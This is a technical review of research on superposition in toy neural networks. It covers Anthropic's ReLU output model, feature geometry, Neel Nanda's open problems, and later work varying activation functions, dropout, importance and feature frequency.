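# Replicating and extending Anthropic's Toy Models of Superposition

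## The original toy model and the problems Nanda set

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a verb" or "this part of the picture contains a curve". A dimension is one of the numbers in a layer's activations, the layer's internal state on a given input. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into parts people can understand, would be far easier if every neuron stood for one feature. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

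This is hard to check in a large model because nobody knows beforehand what its features are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using artificial data with known features. The team, from Anthropic and Harvard, trained very small networks to compress the data through a narrow layer and reconstruct it, and could then see exactly which features the networks preserved and how. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A few months later, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a list of open problems, twenty of which involve rebuilding or altering toy models of this kind. Much of the work since then consists of changing one of the original assumptions and checking how much of the result still holds.

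### Features as directions

The toy models assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activation space. The direction of feature i is W_i, a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the layer. If only features 3 and 8 are active, with strengths x_3 and x_8, the activation vector is x_3W_3 + x_8W_8. The dot product of this vector with W_3 gives an estimate of x_3. When W_3 has length 1 and is perpendicular to W_8, the estimate is exact. When the two directions overlap, feature 8 adds an error of x_8(W_3·W_8), called interference.

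At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a network that tolerates a little interference can represent far more than m features.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on sparsity, the probability S that a feature is zero on a given input. A feature's activation probability is therefore 1 − S. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other. Natural features tend to be rare. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. The trade-off also depends on importance, the weight I_i that errors on feature i carry in the training loss. A floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dogs by breed, while other features may hardly improve its performance.

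### The ReLU output model

Each training example is a vector x of n numbers, one per feature. Every entry is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. The entries are independent, and in most of the experiments they share one value of S. The network then does two things:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first line compresses the n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n. The second line expands them again with the same matrix turned on its side, adds a bias b_i for each feature, and applies a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Because both steps use the same matrix, there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature: it is column i of W. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance,

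L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

The hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating all the hidden vectors, and the weights to match, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The layer therefore has no privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture treats specially, and it makes no sense to ask what an individual hidden "neuron" means. Anthropic's follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), points out that the original experiments were also restricted to unlimited data, where a network cannot memorise its training examples.

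As a baseline Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the final ReLU. This linear model never uses superposition, and the reason is worth working through. Adapting earlier results by Saxe and others on linear networks, they write its loss, up to a constant factor, as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)².

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features with vectors of length 1; Toy Models of Superposition calls this feature benefit. The second sum is interference, and it grows with every overlap, positive or negative. Because WᵀW has rank at most m, the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank matrix approximation implies that the two sums together are at least the total of the n − m smallest importances. Giving each of the m most important features a perpendicular direction and dropping the rest achieves this minimum, so no arrangement with overlaps can do better.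 Sparsity multiplies the whole expression by a common factor, so it doesn't change the best solution.

The basic experiment used n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, so each feature mattered 30 per cent less than the one before it. The top five features account for about 83 per cent of the total importance, and the linear model kept those five at every level of sparsity. With a ReLU on the output, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, that is, always active, the ReLU output model also kept the top five, and it used the bias to output the average value of each feature it dropped.

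As the features became sparser, the ReLU output model began to store more than five features. The additional features first appeared in antipodal pairs, two features in opposite directions along one dimension. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important ones still had a dimension each. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition, some of the overlaps were positive, and the biases had turned negative. A larger run, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, gave essentially the same results.

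A still smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, shows the sequence most clearly. On dense data it stored the two most important features at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

A simple case with two features and one hidden dimension shows why sparsity makes the difference. The features are independent and equally important, and each is either 0 or 1, with probability p of being active.

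One option is to store only the first feature. The network then outputs 0 for the second feature, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is active, so the expected loss is p.

The other option is an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1] with no bias. The hidden number is h = x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The outputs are correct when at most one feature is active. If only the first is active, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If neither is active, both outputs are 0. When both features are active, they cancel, so h = 0, both outputs are 0, and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

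At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.05 for storing one feature and 0.005 for storing the pair. Adding a bias lowers the first loss to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, because the network can output the average of the feature it doesn't store, p, instead of 0. That is still more than nine times the loss for the pair. With that bias, storing the pair has the lower loss whenever p is below one third.

The antipodal pair works only because of the ReLU. Without it, the pair outputs −1 for the inactive feature whenever the other is active, which raises the expected loss to 2p, worse than leaving out a feature altogether. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the contrast in terms of explained variance. As two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, whereas the best linear readout recovers only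 half. In the example with p = 0.05, the antipodal pair already accounts for about 95 per cent of each feature's variance.

The same reasoning carries over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, almost every input has one active feature or none, so the inputs with exactly one largely determine which arrangement is best. If that feature is i, with value 1, the network outputs ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j) for every other feature j, which should be 0. A negative overlap adds no loss, because the ReLU removes it. A small positive overlap also adds no loss if the bias is negative enough to push it below zero, which is why negative biases appear at high sparsity. In a pentagon, for instance, each feature has an overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 with each of the two features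 across from it, so only the neighbours need a negative bias to keep their outputs at zero.

If all features are equally important and the stored ones have vectors of length 1, the problem becomes how to place points far apart on a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves.

### Feature dimensionality

That resemblance led the team to look for regular shapes in larger networks. They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions over a range of sparsities, and asked what fraction of a dimension each feature got. Their measure, feature dimensionality, is

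D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores feature i. The denominator counts how many features share its direction. Shi and colleagues give the same quantity, with top and bottom both multiplied by ‖W_i‖², under the name of capacity.

For an antipodal pair, the numerator is 1. Feature i contributes 1² to the denominator and its partner contributes (−1)², so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and Toy Models of Superposition assigns 0 to a feature that the network has not learned.

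One might expect the values to spread smoothly between 0 and 1 as sparsity changes. They clustered at particular fractions instead, each of which matches a geometric arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they fill | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

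Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, and the formula gives the same values. In a triangle, for example, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The antipodal pair was especially common, and the average stayed at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsities.

A 30-dimensional layer can contain many such shapes in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in one shape don't interfere with those in another. This also explains why the networks show no cluster at 3/5. That would be the average for a triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five points in three dimensions. But a bipyramid consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, so its features appear at 2/3 and 1/2.

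Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometric shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They considered superposition itself much more likely to carry over to real networks. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the structure often looks cleaner when more features share the available space and when training runs longer.

### Nanda's list

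Nanda's problems on superposition form the fifth post in his sequence "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". The post is dated 3 January 2023 in the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. He wrote the sequence mainly for newcomers and graded each problem by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks. A B problem is a substantial project of several weeks or more, a C problem is something like a two- to three-month internship, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs working out. He called the grades rough guesses. He also starred the problems that excited him, including all but the last in the toy-model part.

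Before setting out the problems, Nanda distinguishes bottleneck superposition from neuron superposition more sharply than the original paper had. In bottleneck superposition, the features already exist and a linear map squeezes them into fewer dimensions for later recovery. The ReLU output model is an example. Nanda argues that the first step of the language model GPT-2 Small is another, because it has to distinguish some 50,000 possible tokens (words and pieces of words) with vectors of 768 numbers. In neuron superposition, a layer uses its activation functions to *compute* more new features than it has neurons. Nanda thought this kind more important for reverse engineering but was much more confused about it, since nonlinear functions make interference worse.

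In his first attempt at a toy model, Nanda put the ReLU on the hidden layer instead of the output. The trained network had large positive hidden biases, which kept every hidden ReLU switched on and so made the layer linear again, and large negative output biases, which cancelled the shift. A network that only needs to compress its features doesn't need a ReLU on the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues report a similar problem with a version of their model that had a ReLU on both the hidden layer and the output.

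Nanda also distinguishes between alternating and simultaneous interference. Suppose features A and B share a direction. In alternating interference, one is present and the other absent, and the network has to avoid detecting the absent one. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to detect both. If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, alternating interference occurs with probability about 2p and simultaneous interference with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is nearly one input in ten compared with one in 400. The antipodal pair in the worked example handles alternating interference perfectly but can't handle simultaneous interference at all, and it adds little loss only because simultaneous interference is so rare.

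The twenty toy-model problems fall into groups according to what they change:

| What changes | Problems and grades |
|---|---|
| Noise in the hidden layer | 4.1 (A): add dropout, which sets random hidden values to zero during training, and see whether features line up with the hidden axes |
| Activation function and loss | 4.10 (A–B): replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function. 4.11 (C): find a toy model in which GELU behaves significantly differently. 4.12 (C): build a classifier with cross-entropy loss |
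| Statistics of the features | 4.4 (B): mix fairly common features with very rare ones. 4.7 (A): make every active feature equal 1. 4.8 (B): use discrete values such as 1, 2 and 3. 4.9 (B): draw values from 0.5 to 1 |
| Function to compute | 4.2 (B–C): replicate the absolute value model and vary it. 4.3 (B): compute x². 4.5 (A): compute AND or OR of binary inputs. 4.6 (B): compute max(x, y). 4.13 (C): compute many features at once, such as the maximum of every pair of inputs. 4.14 (C): use several hidden layers |
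| Component or type of interference | 4.15 (C–D): model superposition in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. 4.16 (C–D): build a task that forces a network to deal with simultaneous interference |
| The idea of a feature itself | 4.17 (C): features that are not directions. 4.18 (C): no definite number of features. 4.19 (C): activations that do not break down into features. 4.20 (C): a task that networks can solve with different sets of features |

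Nanda credits the last group of problems to Chris Olah. Their goal is to find counterexamples, which are networks that solve a task in a way that breaks the usual assumptions.

### Who had already reproduced the paper

Of the twenty problems, only 4.2 is explicitly a replication. It covers the absolute value model, a separate network that has to output |x| for each feature and so must compute as well as store. The main model needed replication less because several people outside Anthropic had already rebuilt it. Their comments appear at the end of Elhage and colleagues' paper.

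Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reproduced every plot in the paper's sections on the basic results and on phase changes. The phase diagrams show when a network ignores a feature, stores it in a shared dimension or gives it a dimension of its own. Sachan also reproduced the plot for equally important features, and said that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind repeated the experiments in the same two sections and found an exact solution for the case of two features in one dimension. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots for the basic results, the clusters of feature dimensionality, and the sudden jumps of features between those clusters during training. They described the work as surprisingly easy. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute replicated some of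 the key graphs of the basic results. Becker-Kahn's plots from very small models also fitted the paper's account of geometry and training.

Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at Tübingen, replicated the basic results and the whole section on networks with a ReLU hidden layer, and his findings were identical. He also replicated most of the follow-up on memorisation. That follow-up came out on 5 January 2023, so his comment must be later than the others' first reports.

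The paper describes the reproductions as fully independent of its released code, because the researchers wrote their own programs from the description in an early draft. A bug is therefore an unlikely source of the basic results. The reproductions are weaker evidence on other points, because the authors had invited comments from people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and everyone was rebuilding the same set-up with the same assumptions about the data. None of these five comments mentions the absolute value experiments, so problem 4.2 addressed a real gap. Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which tracks work on Nanda's list, links to finished posts on 4.1 and 4.4. It has only a volunteer's entry from May 2023 for 4.2 and nothing for 4.3.

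Nanda later added a note to the top of his post saying that sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems matter. These are auxiliary networks trained to approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers could use them to look for features directly in a real language model, whereas the toy models could only suggest how such features might be packed together.

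## Changing the activation function, the loss and the noise

The ReLU output model has a single nonlinearity, at the output, and no noise in its hidden layer. Problems 4.1 and 4.7 to 4.12 on Nanda's list change the activation function, the loss, the values that features take, or the amount of noise inside the network.

### Where the nonlinearity sits

The hidden ReLU in Nanda's first attempt ended up with large positive biases because, without them, a ReLU on the bottleneck removes information the network needs, whereas a ReLU at the output removes errors. Suppose one hidden neuron stores an antipodal pair of features as h = ReLU(x_1 − x_2). When only feature 2 is active, x_1 − x_2 is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 and the network loses feature 2. With a hidden bias of 1, the neuron computes x_1 − x_2 + 1, which is never negative for features between 0 and 1. The ReLU then changes nothing,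 and the output biases can cancel the extra 1.

Elhage and colleagues tried a model with two ReLUs, h = ReLU(Wx) and x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), and concluded that it would use the hidden ReLU only "if absolutely forced". When they gave the hidden layer a bias, the model made every bias positive. When they removed the bias but supplied enough features, the model imitated one by averaging over many features. To get interesting results, they kept the model very small, with ten features and five neurons, and trained 1,000 copies for each setting to find the one with the lowest loss.

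In those small models, features lined up with neurons. Many neurons represented a single feature, and more became polysemantic as sparsity increased. The ReLU output model can't show this pattern because rotating its hidden layer leaves its output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. A hidden ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each hidden number separately, so applying it after a rotation gives a different result from applying it before. An L1 penalty on the absolute size of each hidden number also breaks the symmetry. Either change gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, but that doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons.

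### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found by experiment that sparse features share dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) derived an exact condition for sharing in a network with a quadratic activation function. The target is one number, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has D neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and a bias. This network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, whereas the ReLU output model only compresses and recovers its input.

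The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best choice of bias, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

Here k is the kurtosis, which for such a feature is the average of its fourth power. It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, so sparser features have higher kurtosis.

The formula closely resembles the loss of the linear model, with one term for representing each feature correctly and another for interference. In the linear model, sparsity multiplied both terms equally, so it didn't affect the best solution. Here k multiplies only the first term. At k = 3 the two terms have equal weight, and the loss is twice the total squared difference between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances. The Eckart–Young theorem then gives the same solution as before, which is to keep the D most important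 features at right angles and drop the rest. Sharing dimensions can reduce the loss only when k is above 3, where misrepresenting a feature is penalized relatively more than letting it overlap with another.

To find out how much each feature gets, Scherlis and colleagues rewrote the loss in terms of capacity, or feature dimensionality. The capacities add up to at most D. Giving feature i a little more capacity C_i lowers the loss at a rate of 2(‖W_i‖²/C_i)². At the optimum this rate must be the same for all features that share dimensions, since otherwise the network could gain by moving capacity from one to another. If λ is the common value of ‖W_i‖²/C_i, the best allocation for k > 3 is

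C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to D.

At k = 9, the rule becomes C_i = (4/3)(v_i/λ) − 1/3. A feature with v_i below λ/4 gets nothing, and one above λ gets a dimension of its own. Features in between share dimensions. For example, a feature with v_i = 0.625λ gets half a dimension.

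In a network with six features and three neurons, where five of the features have importance 1, the sixth shares dimensions at k = 9 when its importance is between about 0.36 and 1.82. This range shrinks to a single point at k = 3, where the network switches abruptly from ignoring the feature to representing it fully. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of this size, and the results agreed well with the predicted diagram.

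Part of the argument doesn't depend on squaring. The best allocation spreads capacity across features if extra capacity has diminishing returns, and gives each feature either full capacity or none if the returns increase. Scherlis and colleagues found diminishing returns for sparse features in several toy models, but the cut-off at k = 3 is specific to the quadratic model.

### Different feature values

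The same threshold gives a rough idea of what to expect from problems 4.7 to 4.9, which change the values that active features take. If a feature is active with probability p and its sign is random, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of the active values divided by p. This is 9/(5p) for values spread evenly over [−1, 1] and 1/p for values of exactly 1 or −1. At p = 0.4 these are 4.5 and 2.5, so only the features with evenly spread values should share dimensions.

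Nanda's features are zero or positive rather than centred in this way, and the ReLU output model has a different task, so the threshold is only a guide to 4.7. A small check is to calculate the loss directly for two features and one hidden dimension. When both features of an antipodal pair are active, the two squared errors add up to twice the square of the smaller value. The alternative is to store one feature and output the average of the other, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the feature left out. Comparing the two losses gives the last column below.

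| Values of an active feature | Kurtosis with random signs | Quadratic model allows sharing below | Antipodal pair beats storing one feature below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (original) | 1.80/p | p = 0.60 | p = 0.57 |
| Always 1 (4.7) | 1.00/p | p = 0.33 | p = 0.33 |
| 1, 2 or 3 (4.8) | 1.50/p | p = 0.50 | p = 0.48 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 (4.9) | 1.14/p | p = 0.38 | p = 0.39 |

The two sets of thresholds are close and come in the same order. The reason is easiest to see in the last column. When values vary widely, one of two active features is often small, so confusing them adds little error, whereas each collision has its full effect when every active feature equals 1. Features with less varied values should therefore need to be rarer before they share dimensions.

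This covers only two fixed arrangements of two features, so it doesn't predict which shapes larger networks would form. There seem to be no published experiments on the question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online tracker for Nanda's list, has no entries for problems 4.7 or 4.8 and only a volunteer's entry from 30 April 2023 for 4.9.

### GELU in place of ReLU

Problem 4.10 is whether GELU just behaves like a smoother ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For large positive or negative inputs, it is nearly the same as ReLU. Near zero it is approximately x/2 + 0.4x², which is why Nanda noted in 4.11 that it can act more like a quadratic there. For moderately negative inputs it is slightly negative, where ReLU is zero.

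The toy models work with numbers between about −1 and 1, where the two functions differ noticeably. In the antipodal pair from the original worked example, each feature equals 0 or 1. If the network lengthens its vectors a little so that an active feature still produces an output of 1, the inactive partner produces about −0.14 instead of 0, a squared error of about 0.02. With p = 0.05, the pair's total loss is then about 0.007, compared with 0.005 under ReLU. Storing only one feature gives a loss of 0.0475, so superposition is still far better.

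Experiments on trained networks support the same conclusion. Before Nanda published his list, Scherlis and colleagues compared quadratic, ReLU and GELU versions of both their own model and the ReLU output model, with six features in three or five dimensions. In their own model, all three functions gave the same general pattern, with a sudden jump from no capacity to full capacity at low sparsity and a gradual transition through sharing at high sparsity. But the activation function was also part of that model's target (the GELU network had to compute GELUs), so changing it changed the task as well as the network.

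The choice of model made a clearer difference than the choice of activation function. In Anthropic's model, a feature's capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs, while in the quadratic model it changed steadily from 0 to 1. With six features in three dimensions, Anthropic's model also kept a feature in superposition when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which the quadratic model never did. Scherlis and colleagues say that some aspects of the diagrams seem to depend on the activation function, but they don't separate this effect from the model's.

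They explain the plateau at 1/2 geometrically. When a network uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks at right angles to each other, and within a block each feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. The quadratic model tends toward that proportion anyway, so all its features that share dimensions can belong to one large block. Anthropic's model appears to require more freedom in the lengths of its vectors, which many small blocks provide. Block size matters for interpretability because, with small blocks, one can choose axes so that each neuron responds to only a few features.

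These results largely answer problem 4.10 for the question of when features share dimensions, but they don't answer problem 4.11, which asks for a toy model in which GELU behaves significantly differently. The tracker lists a volunteer for both problems from 1 May 2023 but links to no results.

### Changing what the network is trained to do

Problem 4.12 asks for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one option from several. A classifier gives each option a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct option. Elsewhere in the list, Nanda guessed that softmax in language models is very good at cleaning up interference. One reason to expect this is that the correct option always gets the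 highest score if each option has its own direction on a circle, all the vectors have the same length, and only one feature is active. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number then brings the correct option's probability as close to 1 as desired, so two dimensions are enough for any number of options.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment. The tracker has only a volunteer's entry from 10 November 2023, and more recent toy models have mostly kept the original loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), for example, uses a ReLU output and mean squared error.

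A short experiment from 2025 made a more drastic change, partly inspired by cross-entropy. It used a linear network with 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Every training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 was active with probability p, but with a value of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone, so it did not penalize false outputs for the other features.

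To test the network, the experimenters activated one feature at a time and checked whether the corresponding output was the largest. At p = 0.95 this was true of 31 of the 100 features, and at p = 0 they could fairly easily exceed 50. A linear network therefore packed dozens of features into two dimensions, which never happens with the original loss.

But the new loss makes the task very easy. At p = 0 the error is zero whenever every vector has length 1, whatever its direction, so training doesn't push the features apart. Any 100 distinct directions would pass the test if their lengths were exactly equal, and the features that failed had a slightly longer neighbour. At p = 0.95 the background features disturb the target only weakly. A critic who had tried similar losses objected more generally that networks must also read features out with little error, which this loss hardly requires. The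 experimenters conceded that choosing one term of the loss acts like a hidden nonlinearity. Cross-entropy is stricter because raising a wrong option's score lowers the probability of the correct one. The experiment shows that whether a linear network can use superposition depends on the loss as well as the network, but it leaves 4.12 open.

Weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, is a gentler way to change the objective. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used it to control how much superposition a ReLU toy model learned. The larger networks had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 hidden dimensions. A weight decay of 0.1 gave weak superposition, while −1.0, which makes the weights grow, gave strong superposition. The number of features a network stores therefore depends on the training rule as well as the data.

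### Dropout

Problem 4.1 adds dropout to the hidden layer, setting each hidden number to zero with probability r. Like a hidden ReLU, dropout acts on each number separately, so it breaks the rotation symmetry and can create a privileged basis. Nanda asked whether the features would align with the axes and whether the geometric shapes would survive.

Two informal studies tested this with the ReLU output model. One gave all features equal importance and trained many networks with two hidden dimensions, recording the direction of the longest feature vector in each. Without dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, low dropout rates made the vectors avoid the axes, and rates above about 50 per cent made them line up with the axes. Vectors in larger networks also lined up with the axes at high rates. With dense features, the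 effect was much weaker or absent.

The other study used features of decreasing importance. Without dropout, five very sparse features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. With dropout, the networks formed antipodal pairs at most, which lay along the axes, and never stored all five features. The study mainly used a dropout rate of 40 per cent, so the 50 per cent threshold in the equal-importance study is probably not general.

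Dropout had more mixed effects in networks with 20 features and five dimensions. It reduced superposition when features were sparse. When they were dense and differed in importance, it led the network to store some of the less important ones weakly. A dropout rate of 15 per cent gave results between those for 40 per cent and no dropout. Dropout also increased the reconstruction error, so the networks may simply have learned less. To check this, the experimenter stopped training a network without dropout when it reached the same error. That network still had much more superposition than the networks with dropout, so poor training alone doesn't explain the difference.

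The suggested explanation for the reduction is that a feature spread over n neurons has a probability of only (1 − r)ⁿ of losing none of them to dropout. At r = 0.4, this is 60 per cent for one neuron and 36 per cent for two. But the loss depends on how much dropout damages the feature as well as how often, and spreading the feature reduces the damage from dropping any one neuron.

For two antipodal pairs at right angles in two dimensions, dropout gives the same expected squared error whether the pairs lie along the axes or at 45 degrees to them. This assumes one active feature of value 1, vectors of length 1 and no biases. Along the axes, dropout erases the active feature with probability r, so the expected error is r. At 45 degrees, dropping one hidden number halves the active feature's output, which reduces the expected error on that feature to r(1 + r)/2. But it also gives one of the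 perpendicular features a false output of 1/2, which adds r(1 − r)/2 and brings the total back to r.

The two orientations therefore tie at every dropout rate. Smaller effects, such as biases and inputs with several active features, must determine which one is preferred, and this may be why the preference changes with the dropout rate. The survival probability alone would always favour the axes, which is not what happened at low rates.

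False outputs offer a better explanation for the missing pentagon. The pentagon relies on a negative bias to remove the overlap of about 0.31 between neighbours. If one corner lies on the first axis, dropping the first hidden number raises the overlap between the next two corners to about 0.56, which is too large for a bias set for 0.31 to remove. Antipodal pairs along the axes don't have this problem because dropout can zero an active feature's output but can't make another feature appear active.

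*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) had given a theoretical reason why dropout might have the opposite effect on individual neurons. It treats a network as a noisy communication channel. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers and the network keeps no backup copies, its information capacity falls from C to about C(1 − D)^N. A network that stores information redundantly can keep about C(1 − D). With D = 0.2 and three layers, that is 80 per cent of the original capacity instead of 51 per cent. Redundancy spreads each input over several neurons, so dropout should discourage neurons that respond to only one thing.

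Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested dropout on networks that had to compute whether certain groups of input bits contained an odd number of ones (their parity). The networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons, and dropout ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. To count features without knowing them beforehand, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and measured each learned feature's share of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is the exponential of the entropy of those shares, so ten equally active features count as ten, and a rarely active one adds little.

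Dropout lowered this count steadily, by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most. Bereska and colleagues argue that this is compatible with redundancy. If each feature takes up several neurons, the neurons become more polysemantic, but the network has room for fewer features. The result agrees with the toy models on the amount of superposition, and it comes from networks that compute instead of only compressing. It is less direct evidence, because the count depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Bereska and colleagues also call their dropout findings preliminary.

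## Unequal importance, unequal frequency and correlated features

Most of the experiments so far used independent, equally common features, and many also made them equally important. Natural features differ widely in importance and frequency, and many tend to occur together.

### Importance

Elhage and colleagues isolated the effect of importance with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. A network could ignore the second feature, store it in an antipodal pair with the first, or give it the whole dimension and drop the first.

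To predict the boundaries between these outcomes, they compared the losses of three sets of weights: [1, 0], [1, −1] and [0, 1]. The earlier comparison between an antipodal pair and storing one feature carries over, with errors on the second feature weighted by its importance, I. If both features are active with probability p, ignoring the second costs I times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4), and the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. For I up to 1, the pair has the lower loss when

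p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

This gives the same limit as before, 0.57, for equally important features, but only 0.16 when one feature is ten times as important as the other. Features of unequal importance therefore have to be rarer to share a dimension, and otherwise the less important one drops out.

At each boundary two loss curves cross, so the best weights jump even though the loss changes continuously. The trained networks showed the same sharp changes, except in a blurry patch where the three regions meet. With three features in two dimensions, a sufficiently important third feature could also take its own dimension while the other two formed a pair in the remaining one.

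Tom McGrath went beyond these three sets of weights and calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights in a network without biases. His calculation treats inputs with zero and nonzero features separately, then integrates only where the ReLU's input is positive, because the function is linear there. Many of the minima resembled the three standard solutions, but one kind could turn smoothly into another as sparsity changed, which explains the blurry patch. Some loss surfaces had two minima, and the better one could be much harder to reach in training.

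McGrath also found a fourth regime, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and have the same sign. The network then outputs (x_1 + x_2)/2 for both features, so it can't distinguish them. This happens when features are dense and both are important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could occur without correlated features.

The merged solution seems to have an advantage because the network has no bias. With equal importances, it has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, whereas ignoring one feature without a bias gives p/3. The merged output includes something like an average value, which a network without biases can't produce any other way. With a bias, ignoring one feature also gives p/3 − p²/4, so the advantage disappears. This regime may therefore be a poor guide to the full model.

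### Frequency

Making a feature rarer is partly like making it less important, because errors on it add less to the average loss. But a rare feature also interferes with other features less often. Problem 4.4 on Nanda's list is to find out what happens when fairly common and very rare features compete for the same dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues had tried a small version of this with five equally important features in two dimensions. When every feature was active with probability 0.05, the features formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the four common features formed two antipodal pairs and the network no longer stored the rare one. As with importance, the change came where the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed. Training often ended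 in the worse arrangement, so the team had to fit each network several times and keep the best result.

Jain's *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy* addresses problem 4.4 by giving the features of the ReLU output model different sparsities. Networks with thousands of features need a different approach because no single shape can describe them.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, developed such an approach for features with the same statistics. With many features, the interference in each output is the sum of many small contributions, so it behaves like normally distributed noise. Three numbers then describe the whole network: how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, the bias, and the variance of the noise.

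Training can set the first two freely, but the noise has a minimum. If each feature contributes to its own output with weight 1, its squared overlaps with the other features add up to at least n/m − 1 on average, because WᵀW has rank at most m. Multiplying by the variance of a feature gives the smallest possible noise variance. Cowsik and colleagues constructed weights that reach this minimum and look like a Persian rug when plotted. The loss with these weights matched that of trained networks.

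When m/n is far below p, the loss per feature is about p/3, no better than always outputting zero. When m/n is far above p, the loss falls to about p²n/m, apart from a logarithmic factor.

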